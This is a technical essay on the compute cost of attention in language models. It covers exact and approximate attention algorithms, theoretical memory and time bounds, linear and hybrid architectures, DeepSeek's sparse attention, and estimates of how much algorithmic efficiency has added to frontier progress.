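
Cutting attention's computation by a factor of twenty instead of ten would raise the first speedup only from 1.12 to 1.13. A lab that works mostly with short sequences would gain very little from further improvements in attention until it moved more of its work to long ones. But faster attention is a reason to make that move, as DeepSeek did when it began training V4.1-Flash at 64,000 tokens, so a lab's current division of compute may understate how much a new method would eventually help it.

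## How far attention can be cut before accuracy falls

The speedups calculated above assume that a new method can make attention ten times more efficient without making the model worse. Some efficiency gains don't affect accuracy, because they change only the order in which a chip does the work. Larger gains change what the model computes, and cutting too much computation makes the model lose details from long texts. Most developers avoid this by letting some part of the model search the whole text, but the computation for that part still grows with the square of the text's length.

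### Savings that cost nothing

FlashAttention gives the same output as ordinary attention, apart from tiny rounding differences. A straightforward implementation of attention writes out the whole table of scores, applies softmax to each row and multiplies by the values. For a million tokens, the table has a trillion entries per head, or 2 terabytes at two bytes each, and the chip would spend most of its time moving entries to and from main memory. FlashAttention avoids writing out the table by processing the keys and values in blocks. For each query, it keeps a running sum of the exponentials of the scores and a running sum of the values weighted by those exponentials.

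The earlier example with "The cat sat" shows why this works. Suppose the first block contains "The" and "cat", whose exponentials are 1.00 and 7.39. The totals after this block are 8.39 and (10, 73.9). The second block adds "sat", with an exponential of 2.72, and the totals become 11.11 and (37.2, 101.1). Dividing the second total by the first gives (3.3, 9.1), the same output as before. Real programs also subtract the largest score so far from every score to keep the exponentials from becoming too large to store.

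The method still compares every query with every earlier key and needs the full KV cache. It makes attention faster by a constant factor, but compute still grows quadratically with context length.

### How a summary can replace the cache

If a program knew the query in advance, it could read the text once, keep the two totals and discard the tokens. During decoding, however, each new token brings a new query after the model has read the text, so a streaming algorithm needs a summary from which it can estimate both totals for later queries.

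SubGen builds this summary from clusters of similar keys. Zandieh and colleagues designed it to work as follows:

1. When a new key arrives, the algorithm measures its distance to one representative key from each cluster. If the nearest representative is close enough, the key joins that cluster. Otherwise it becomes the representative of a new one.
2. For each cluster, the algorithm stores the number of keys and a fixed number of random samples. It updates the samples so that every key in the cluster always has the same chance of being among them.
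3. It also keeps a fixed number of key-value pairs from the whole text, and prefers pairs with long value vectors because these can change the output most.
4. When a query arrives, the algorithm estimates the sum of exponentials from the clusters. If a cluster has 1,000 keys and the exponentials of its samples average 3, it contributes 3,000. The algorithm estimates the other total from the stored pairs, corrects for its preference for long values, and divides.

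SubGen did better than two eviction methods on questions about long texts. Its memory use grows with the number of clusters instead of the number of tokens. But if a text keeps introducing new kinds of content, the number of clusters may grow as fast as the text, and SubGen then saves no memory.

*Streaming Attention Approximation via Discrepancy Theory* (Kochetkova, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) presents BalanceKV, an algorithm that splits the tokens into two halves that give nearly the same totals for any query. It can then discard one half and count each remaining token twice.

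A purely random split of a million tokens of similar weight would leave the halves differing by about the weight of a thousand tokens. BalanceKV places the tokens one at a time and chooses a half at random, but with odds that favour reducing the current imbalance. If the query and key vectors are not too long, the difference between the halves grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

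The algorithm can't store the whole text while splitting it, so it works in batches. It fills a batch, keeps half the tokens and sets them aside. When the tokens kept from two batches fill a new one, it halves that batch too. After ten halvings, each remaining token stands for 1,024 original tokens. The algorithm handles tokens with long and short values separately, because a few very long values would unbalance the split.

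Halving the error takes about twice as many tokens with BalanceKV, compared with four times as many with independent random sampling. In tests on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, BalanceKV matched or beat established eviction methods such as SnapKV, which choose tokens based on the end of the prompt.

The guarantee is weaker when attention must pick out a single fact, because the permitted error grows with both an accuracy setting ε and how concentrated the attention is. Suppose a text has a million tokens, each with a value vector of length 1. If the attention is spread evenly, the error is at most ε. If it all falls on one token, the permitted error is 1,000ε, so a setting of 0.01 allows an error ten times as large as the value vector being retrieved. Reliable retrieval requires a much smaller ε and therefore more memory.

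### Texts that no algorithm can summarise

Haris and Onak (2025) proved in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* that a streaming algorithm in general needs on the order of nd bits of memory for n tokens with vectors of d numbers. Their proof uses the INDEX problem, in which Alice has a table of zeros and ones with n rows and d columns. Bob wants to know one entry, but Alice doesn't know which one and can send him only one message. It has been proved that this message needs on the order of nd bits, in effect the whole table, even if Bob is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

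An attention algorithm with a small memory would let Alice get away with a shorter message:

1. Alice and Bob agree in advance on n keys that are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. Alice gives the algorithm n tokens. Each token has one of these keys, and its value is the matching row of her table.
3. Alice sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
4. Bob enters a query that points in the direction of the key for the row he wants. He makes the query so long that softmax puts almost all the weight on that token. The output is then almost exactly the row, and he reads off the entry.

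With a million tokens, the query in the proof gives all the other tokens together at most about a millionth of the attention weight. Alice can't solve the puzzle with a short message, so the algorithm's memory can't be small either.

The proof also covers approximate answers, as long as each number in the output is correct to within a fixed percentage. It requires the vector length d to be at least proportional to the logarithm of n, so that enough nearly perpendicular keys can exist. For shorter vectors, the limit is about d·eᵈ bits, which SubGen achieves.

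This theorem allows savings by a constant factor. An ordinary cache stores 2d numbers per token at 16 bits each, or 32·n·d bits for n tokens. Storing each number in fewer bits lowers only the constant 32, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem rules out any method that works on every possible text and whose memory grows more slowly than the text.

### When attention can take less than quadratic time

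In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a similar limit on time. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain the result in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*. It applies to vectors whose length d grows with the logarithm of n, and depends on B, the largest number in any query, key or value. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), an algorithm can approximate attention in time almost proportional to n. Otherwise, no algorithm can do substantially better than quadratic time, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles can't be solved much faster than by trying every answer.

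Small numbers help because they keep the scores small. When a score x is close to zero, eˣ is about 1 + x, and the sum of the weighted values for a query q becomes

Σ (1 + q·kᵢ) vᵢ = Σ vᵢ + (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

Neither sum on the right depends on the query, so the algorithm can compute both once and reuse them for every query instead of comparing all pairs of tokens. The approximation fails for larger scores. At x = 0.1 it gives 1.1 instead of 1.105, but at x = 5 it gives 6 instead of 148. Adding higher powers of x improves the approximation but quickly increases the number of sums to compute.

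Small scores also make the attention weights nearly equal. A model that has to find one clause in a long contract needs a high score for that clause and low scores for everything else, and the fast algorithm stops working under those conditions.

Gupta and colleagues found an algorithm that works for attention scores of any size when the head size d is fixed. Its running time for n tokens grows as n²⁻¹ᐟᵈ, ignoring smaller factors. With the common head size of 128, this is only about 10% less than n² for a million tokens, and the smaller factors could easily cancel the gain.

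### When memory can grow more slowly than the text

*Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention* uses the looser kind of accuracy that BalanceKV provides. Chen and colleagues proved that this allows large memory savings if no query can match a key too strongly. If R is the largest possible score, their algorithm needs memory of about e<sup>R</sup>/ε, while BalanceKV needs about e<sup>2R</sup>/ε. No algorithm can do much better than theirs over a wide range of R.

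Ignoring smaller factors, the new formula gives about 3,200 for a text of a million tokens with R = 3.45 and ε = 0.01, while the old one gives 100,000. The saving disappears as R rises. At about R = 9, the new formula gives a million, the number of tokens in the text.

When scores are very small, Chen and colleagues summarize the low powers of the score with running totals, like those in the formula above. They summarize the remaining powers with a balanced subset of the tokens, as BalanceKV does. Combining the two needs even less memory than 1/ε. In one case the memory grows only as 1/√ε, so an ε of 0.0001 needs about 100 units instead of 10,000.

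### What the theorems leave open

Four months later, the same group compared these formulas with real models in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They report that queries and keys often have lengths of 15 to 20 in trained models with 128 numbers per vector. The largest possible score would then be between 20 and 35, and e<sup>R</sup> between about 400 million and 2 quadrillion. Taken literally, the formula requires more memory than the text itself, yet methods that discard most of the cache often work.

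One reason is that real queries rarely point in the same direction as a key. The researchers measured the angles in three models with 8 billion parameters, leaving out the first token, which tends to attract attention regardless of its content. In most of their measurements, the exponent in the formula fell from R to about 0.6R. They also proved that, under these conditions, discarding tokens at random is close to optimal when the queries are not yet known. This helps explain why random choice often does nearly as well as more elaborate methods.

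Even the improved formula doesn't fully explain why compression works so well. It gives about 150,000 tokens at the lower end of the range and more than a billion at the upper end, and the proof multiplies these numbers by at least 96. Real texts are evidently easier to compress than the hardest texts with the same angles.

A compression method can do better than random sampling if it has some information about future queries. *The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method needs this information to beat random sampling consistently once attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens. If a method can predict which few passages of a report a user will ask about, it can discard the rest. A telephone directory is much harder to compress because a user might ask for any name in it.

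The memory bounds also treat keys and values as arbitrary vectors, but a model computes them from text. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes 17 bits, so a million tokens take about 2 megabytes, while the baseline cache for the same text takes 250 gigabytes. Recomputing the cache from the text whenever it is needed would be far too slow, but because this is possible in principle, the cache holds much less information than its size suggests.

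Finally, the theorems cover only methods that imitate ordinary attention. A developer can instead train a model from the start with a mechanism that needs less compute, and the model may learn to compensate for the mechanism's limits. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Linear attention and lightning attention

Linear attention drops the exponential and uses the score itself as the weight. The model then needs only the sum of the products vᵢkᵢᵀ, a square table of numbers that it updates with each token. In lightning attention, the version MiniMax used, the update is

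Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,

where S is the table and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes older tokens fade. To read from the table, the model multiplies it by the query. Lightning attention processes the text in blocks so that the chip can do this work efficiently.

With vectors of 128 numbers, the table has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text is. An ordinary cache reaches that size after only 64 tokens. But at most 128 keys can be exactly perpendicular in this space. With more keys than that, a query for one token also retrieves parts of others, and there is no exponential to suppress this interference.

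Newer versions reduce the interference. In Gated DeltaNet, the model removes what the table holds for a key before writing the new value. It also sets how much of the old table to keep at each token. Kimi Linear uses a refinement of this idea.

While developing MiniMax-01, MiniMax found that its models with only linear attention did well on many tests but could not reliably retrieve items from their context. Keeping full attention in one layer out of eight solved this in its tests, and it built the released model that way.

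### Kimi Linear and the three-to-one mix

In Kimi Linear, three layers of linear attention alternate with one layer of full attention. Moonshot compared several mixes by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *What Broke & Why* gives the results.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
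| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

Models with one linear-attention layer for each full-attention layer predicted text about as well as models with three, but they need twice as many full-attention layers and so roughly twice the cache. With seven linear layers for each full one, predictions were slightly worse. Retrieval is more sensitive to this ratio than perplexity is, and it improves sharply as the share of full-attention layers rises to about one in four.

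Besides the fourfold smaller cache and 6.3-fold faster generation, Moonshot got modestly better results on standard tests than with full attention, according to *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention*. It still kept the full-attention layers because linear attention alone struggles with "precise memory retrieval and exact copying".

Kimi Linear's computation still grows quadratically with sequence length because a quarter of its layers compare every pair of tokens. At very long lengths, these layers do nearly all of the attention arithmetic, so that arithmetic can't fall by more than a factor of four. By the formula in the previous section, a fourfold cut in attention arithmetic would make Llama 3.1 405B process a million-token sequence 2.7 times as fast, while a tenfold cut would make it four times as fast. Kimi Linear's speedup in generation exceeds four only because of the larger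 batches.

Other developers have chosen similar mixes. The small Qwen3.5 model in *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) also has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, and IBM's small Granite 4.0 model has nine. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 as models that use full attention in a minority of their layers, though some use sliding windows instead of linear attention in the others.

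### Where hybrids keep distant information

Until recently, it was unclear why a few full-attention layers make so much difference. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu et al., 2026) compares six kinds of hybrid and an ordinary transformer, all trained on the same data. Every second layer of each hybrid had full attention. Three of the hybrids used sliding windows of different sizes in their other layers, and three used linear attention or similar mechanisms.

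All seven designs predicted ordinary text about equally well. They differed on words that depend on distant parts of the text, but the differences shrank with more training, and the hybrids ended up close to the ordinary transformer.

The researchers then restricted some layers of the trained models to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Predictions of words that depend on distant text became much worse when they restricted the full-attention layers, but little changed when they restricted the layers that use less compute. This was true even for linear attention, which can in principle carry information from any distance. In another test, they hid an item in a long text and checked at which layer it could be detected in the model's internal state. The information appeared almost entirely at full-attention layers.

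They also found that a larger sliding window can slow learning, an effect they call "Large-Window Laziness". A model with a window of 2,048 tokens can predict most words from nearby text, so its full-attention layers get little practice at searching further back. With a window of 128 tokens, those layers have to start searching further back sooner in training. Removing token position information from the full-attention layers of a small-window hybrid also improved its use of long texts.

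These models were small, with at most about 500 million parameters excluding their vocabulary tables, and were trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens. If the pattern holds at larger sizes, better linear attention would save training time but do little to improve the finished model's long-range abilities, which depend on the full-attention layers.

Other work supports this conclusion. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers use stored knowledge and very short contexts well, but that models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Linear layers learn such recall so slowly that even much longer training probably wouldn't let them replace attention across a million tokens. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing the attention layers from a hybrid multiplied its perplexity by about 82, while removing the linear layers multiplied it by more than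 35,000. The hybrid therefore relies mainly on its linear layers for ordinary text prediction.

Linear layers also help with retrieval indirectly. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that they build the query that a full-attention layer then uses to search the text. A developer who replaced the linear layers carelessly could damage retrieval without changing the full-attention layers.

Hybrids can outperform ordinary transformers while using less compute, so moderate savings need not reduce accuracy. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) cites cases in which hybrids had lower prediction error and better test results. One theoretical reason is that recurrent layers, which carry a state forward from token to token, are better suited to tracking things that change, such as the position of a piece in a game.

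### MiniMax's change of direction

MiniMax used its one-in-eight design again for M1, but returned to full attention in every layer for M2, released in October 2025. Its engineers explained that hybrids had looked as good as full attention on earlier tests, but that larger hybrids showed weaknesses in complex, multi-step reasoning. The software for linear attention was also less mature. For example, it was more sensitive to low numerical precision and harder to combine with methods for reusing the cache between requests.

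The first of these reasons has some theoretical support. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* examines tasks in which a model has to internally look up one fact, use it to look up another, and so on. It proves that even an enormous number of linear layers can't make up for missing full-attention layers on such tasks. A model that writes out its intermediate steps may avoid the problem, because it can search the text again at each step.

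MiniMax's experience doesn't show that hybrids fail in general. Moonshot later used a hybrid for Kimi K3, with a newer form of linear attention and full attention in about a quarter of the layers, compared with MiniMax's eighth. Differences in the share of full attention, the type of linear attention and the software could each explain why MiniMax gave up hybrids and Moonshot didn't. By June 2026 MiniMax had switched to sparse attention.

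### DeepSeek's indexer

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V3.2, chooses tokens in two stages. First, a small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, using its own short queries and keys. For each head, it computes the dot product of query and key, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by a weight that depends on the current token. The token's score is the sum over all heads. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Despite its name, the indexer is unrelated to lightning attention.

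The main attention now does a fixed amount of work per query, but the indexer still processes every earlier token. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* estimates that the indexer needs one-eighth as much compute as full attention. Its heads have half the total width, it has no values to add up, and it uses 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and each of these differences halves the compute. The table uses this estimate, and its unit is the compute needed for full attention to one token.

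| Earlier tokens | Full attention | Indexer | Attention to selected tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4.0× |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 7.1× |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 2,048 | 7.9× |

The saving never exceeds eightfold, however long the text becomes. DeepSeek's measured costs for prompts are consistent with this limit. For generated tokens, the cost rises about 20 times more slowly than with full attention, but it still rises with every added token. The model must also keep the whole cache, because the next query may attend to tokens that the current one skipped.

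Keeping every token protects accuracy, because a streaming method has to discard tokens before it receives the queries they might be relevant to. DeepSeek's indexer selects tokens after it receives the query, so the limit Haverbeck and colleagues proved for compression without knowledge of future queries doesn't apply to it.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* merges tokens before the indexer scores them, which shrinks the cache and leaves the indexer fewer entries to search. In the layers that merge groups of four, each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, with weights the model computes from the tokens themselves. Four of the eight also contribute to the neighbouring entry, so the text doesn't break abruptly at the boundaries.

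The layers that merge groups of 128 tokens give the model a coarse view of the whole text. Both kinds of layer also attend to a small window of recent, unmerged tokens, since nearby words usually matter most.

A text twice as long still has twice as many entries to examine for each new token. By the earlier estimate, attention takes about 197 billion FLOPs for the millionth token and would take about 385 billion for the two-millionth, because only the attention to selected entries stays constant. The total for a whole text therefore grows almost with the square of its length. According to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1 saves more by reusing cache entries and the indexer's choices across layers. This again reduces the computation without changing how it grows with length.

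It is hard to tell how much accuracy DeepSeek gave up for these savings. V4-Pro retrieves less accurately beyond 128,000 tokens, but so do many other models, and DeepSeek has not published a version of V4-Pro with full attention for comparison.

### How few tokens are enough

Controlled tests on smaller models show more clearly where accuracy begins to fall. *SOCKET* (Joshi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of selecting tokens in Ministral-3-8B, an already trained model from Mistral, on difficult tasks with 32,000 tokens of text. The model scored 89.2 on these tasks with full attention.

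| Method | 1 in 5 tokens | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOCKET | 89.9 | 89.5 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| PQCache | 88.2 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 84.3 |
| Quest | 87.2 | 77.0 | 82.1 | 81.1 |
| MagicPig | 79.5 | 62.6 | 45.7 | 41.6 |

With the best methods, the model could ignore 95% of the tokens and lose about one point of accuracy. At 98%, it lost four to five points. Quest selects whole pages of neighbouring tokens. Its score recovered when it kept fewer than one token in ten, because the researchers then gave it smaller pages.

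Exact retrieval suffers larger losses than average scores show. On a task that requires finding a particular code among many similar ones, the model scored 100 with full attention, 93 with SOCKET at one token in 20, and 82 at one in 50. Its scores for tracing variables through the text stayed at 100 at all three settings. A developer could therefore cut attention severely and see no harm on many tests, even though an agent that needed one exact line from a large program would make more mistakes.

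A model that ignores 95% of the tokens is less than 20 times as fast, because selecting which tokens to ignore also takes time. SOCKET selects them by hashing, which places similar vectors in the same numbered bucket. It hashes each key 60 times, using a different random division of the space each time, and stores the key's bucket numbers in 600 bits. For each query, it estimates the probability that the query belongs in each bucket, then scores every key by adding up the probabilities for that key's buckets. The model then applies ordinary attention to the tokens with the highest scores.

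The key and value of one token take 4,096 bits at ordinary precision. Reading 600 bits for every token in the context would limit the reduction in memory traffic to about sevenfold, even if the model selected hardly any tokens. In practice, SOCKET generated text up to 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention.

Search engines find similar vectors without examining every one, and a commenter on *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* asked why attention can't do the same. Joshi and colleagues mention a method that does, using a graph that links similar keys. But following the links requires reading from scattered places in memory, which graphics processors do slowly, so the method runs the search on an ordinary processor and loses time. The commenter wondered whether Google, which designs its own chips and is very good at search, had already solved this problem. If a leading lab has, its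 models may use far less computation for attention than any published design.

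## How much efficiency gains have added to the frontier, and who benefits

The largest known gain in the efficiency of language models came from adopting attention. Methods that make attention more efficient have added little by the usual measure, which is the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. But this measure leaves out most of what happens after pretraining, where more efficient attention helps most. Leading labs also haven't used their savings to cut spending on compute, which grows three- or fourfold every year.

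### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement without using it. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, calculate it as

CEG = compute of the baseline model / compute of the improved model,

where the two models perform equally well. They estimate the compute of each model by multiplying its active parameters by its number of training steps.

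One example is rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which tell a model the order of its tokens. After 100,000 training steps each, a model with RoPE and 65 million parameters did about as well on language tests as BERT, an older model with 110 million parameters. RoPE's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is therefore 110/65, or about 1.7. A developer could use this gain to train the same model with less compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would otherwise have needed 1.7 times as much. Researchers call actual compute multiplied by the gain "effective compute".

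The usual historical baseline is a field-wide estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which adds up to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the period.

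The data are consistent with halving times from about 2 to 22 months. The total gain would be only about 38-fold at 22 months and implausibly large at two. Parker Whitfill has also argued that models trained with more compute tend to have better algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Correcting for this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

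### What attention methods scored

Sanderson and colleagues broke progress down into individual methods. They first estimated CEGs from published results, then trained small models themselves.

| Method | CEG from published results | Speedup that CEG doesn't count | CEG in tests, 50 million parameters | CEG in tests, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50 | | not tested | not tested |
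| Sparse attention | 4.8–7 | | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| FlashAttention | 1 | Training 2–4 times as fast | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | Decoding 12 times as fast | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| RoPE | 1.7 | | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| Layer normalization | 1.67 | | 1.836 | 1.421 |

The published estimates for sparse attention are probably too high. The upper estimate comes from DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, which sped up the attention operation alone, by nine times in the forward pass and six times in the backward pass, at 64,000 tokens. Attention takes about 25% of the arithmetic in Llama 3.1 405B at that length, so making it seven times as fast would make the whole computation only 1.27 times as fast.

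The lower estimate comes from a 2019 model that matched a rival with more than twice as many parameters. The 2019 model took 0.55 units of time per training step, and the rival took 1.33. Sanderson and colleagues multiplied the ratio of the times by the ratio of the parameters to get 4.8. But extra parameters themselves make each step slower, so this probably counts some of the saving twice. The times alone give a factor of 2.4.

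Sanderson and colleagues gave FlashAttention a CEG of 1 because it performs the same arithmetic as standard attention, only faster. If they had judged it by speed, as they did sparse attention, it would have scored between 2 and 4.

In their own tests, the researchers trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for 50,000 steps each. They counted how many steps each method needed to match the baseline's final loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. If a method never matched it, they counted how many steps the baseline had needed to match that method's best result. By this measure, the smaller model learned about half as efficiently with sparse attention as without it, while the larger one did about as well either way. FlashAttention barely changed how efficiently the models learned, but it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller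 model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that sparse attention benefits only larger models, but their tests are weak support for this. They tested only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, and stopped at 50,000 steps, when full training of such a model takes about 600,000. They also counted every step as the same amount of compute for a given model size, so their comparison ignored the reason to use sparse attention, which is that it does less arithmetic.

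The results also contain some noise. FlashAttention computes the same output as ordinary attention, so its true CEG should be 1, but it scored 1.063 in the smaller model. Sparse attention's score of 0.964 could therefore easily differ from 1 by chance. That score also conflicts with the losses in the same table. The larger model finished at a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, and since lower loss is better, sparse attention should have scored above 1 by the paper's own rule.

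### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested scale dependence more carefully. They define CEG as a function of compute, f(C), instead of a single number. A developer who uses the new method with compute C/f(C) gets the same result as one who uses the old method with compute C. If f is the same at every budget, the method helps small and large developers equally.

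Researchers removed components one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components gave a gain of less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. In these small models, the transformer and all the other changes since before it gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, but multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Multiplying the compute-equivalent gains from several papers will therefore probably overstate the total.

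The move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes tokens one after another, was one of two changes that looked much more valuable at larger scale. The researchers trained both designs at several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs gives a 352-fold gain.

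The other was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised growing the model much faster than the amount of training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this change had improved efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023, and that everything else they included had improved it 2.6-fold.

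Together these come to about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes account for 88% of the total:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold figure. Better data or many small improvements could account for the gap. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When the researchers made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

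Because some efficiency gains vary with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. If developers train mixture-of-experts transformers on ever larger budgets, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But it stays constant relative to an ordinary transformer, because the mixture of experts gives the same twofold gain every year.

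Sparse attention saves almost nothing at 4,000 tokens and a great deal at a million, so its gain over full attention should also rise whenever developers lengthen their training sequences, even if nobody improves the method. A small test with short texts can't show this benefit.

### What training loss leaves out

All these measurements rely on loss, mostly pretraining loss. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal that labs limit their progress partly by pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the response, lists the losses of four OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

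| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140 with nearly equal losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the companies measured loss on different data and that the AECI scores came from different test settings. The OpenAI comparison is still useful because it uses only OpenAI's own losses.

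CEG doesn't capture much of the effect of faster attention. Multi-query attention gets a CEG of 1 because it doesn't help a model learn from text, but in its original test on a translation model it cut decoding time from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token. If decoding takes 70% of a reinforcement learning step and becomes 12.1 times as fast, the step takes 0.3 + 0.7/12.1, or 36%, of its original time. A developer could then run 2.8 times as many steps in the same time. The speedup in a modern model would be different, but a method with no measurable effect on pretraining can still make reinforcement learning much faster.

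Loss is also a poor measure of how well a model uses distant text, as Qiao and colleagues' comparison of hybrids showed. An agent that can keep half a million tokens of work in its context may be much more useful than one that can't, even if both have the same loss.

Gundlach and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, reasoning and savings in time out of their total. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer costs much more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Cheaper long answers plausibly contributed to this acceleration, but no one has measured how much.

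### The newest estimates

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Most rest on few data points because labs rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Counting all training, including reinforcement learning, the essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) puts the yearly gain at about sixfold.

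| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from individual changes | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023, from past models | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (December 2025) | Performance on many benchmarks | About 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

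The higher figures probably include a lot of progress that isn't algorithmic. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, especially text written by stronger models. An early example is DistilBERT, which learned from BERT's outputs. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

Labs can measure their own progress more directly, but the result depends on the comparison they choose. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the lab could instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOPs.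 If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that labs use the first calculation and probably repeat it every few months. If so, scale dependence would inflate their figures much less than it inflates comparisons with a ten-year-old design.

In December 2026 Anthropic gave some of the best evidence yet that a leading developer relies heavily on efficiency. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier, so most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 2.7 times as much compute as a model they far surpassed. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but also called compute "perhaps the most important resource".

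OpenAI's pretraining losses suggest even faster progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models, which the company tested on its own unpublished code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about the reason. The loss might have fallen faster because of better methods, larger training runs or training data that more closely resembles the test.

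None of these figures isolates the contribution of attention. The algorithmic progress that Kaplan credits can include almost anything apart from compute, such as training data and reinforcement learning methods. The figures show that efficiency has been very important to the frontier, but they can't tell us whether any particular method of improving it has been.

### The access effect and the performance effect

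An efficiency gain can help developers who are behind, developers who are ahead, or both. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach a given level of capability, and a performance effect, in which each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

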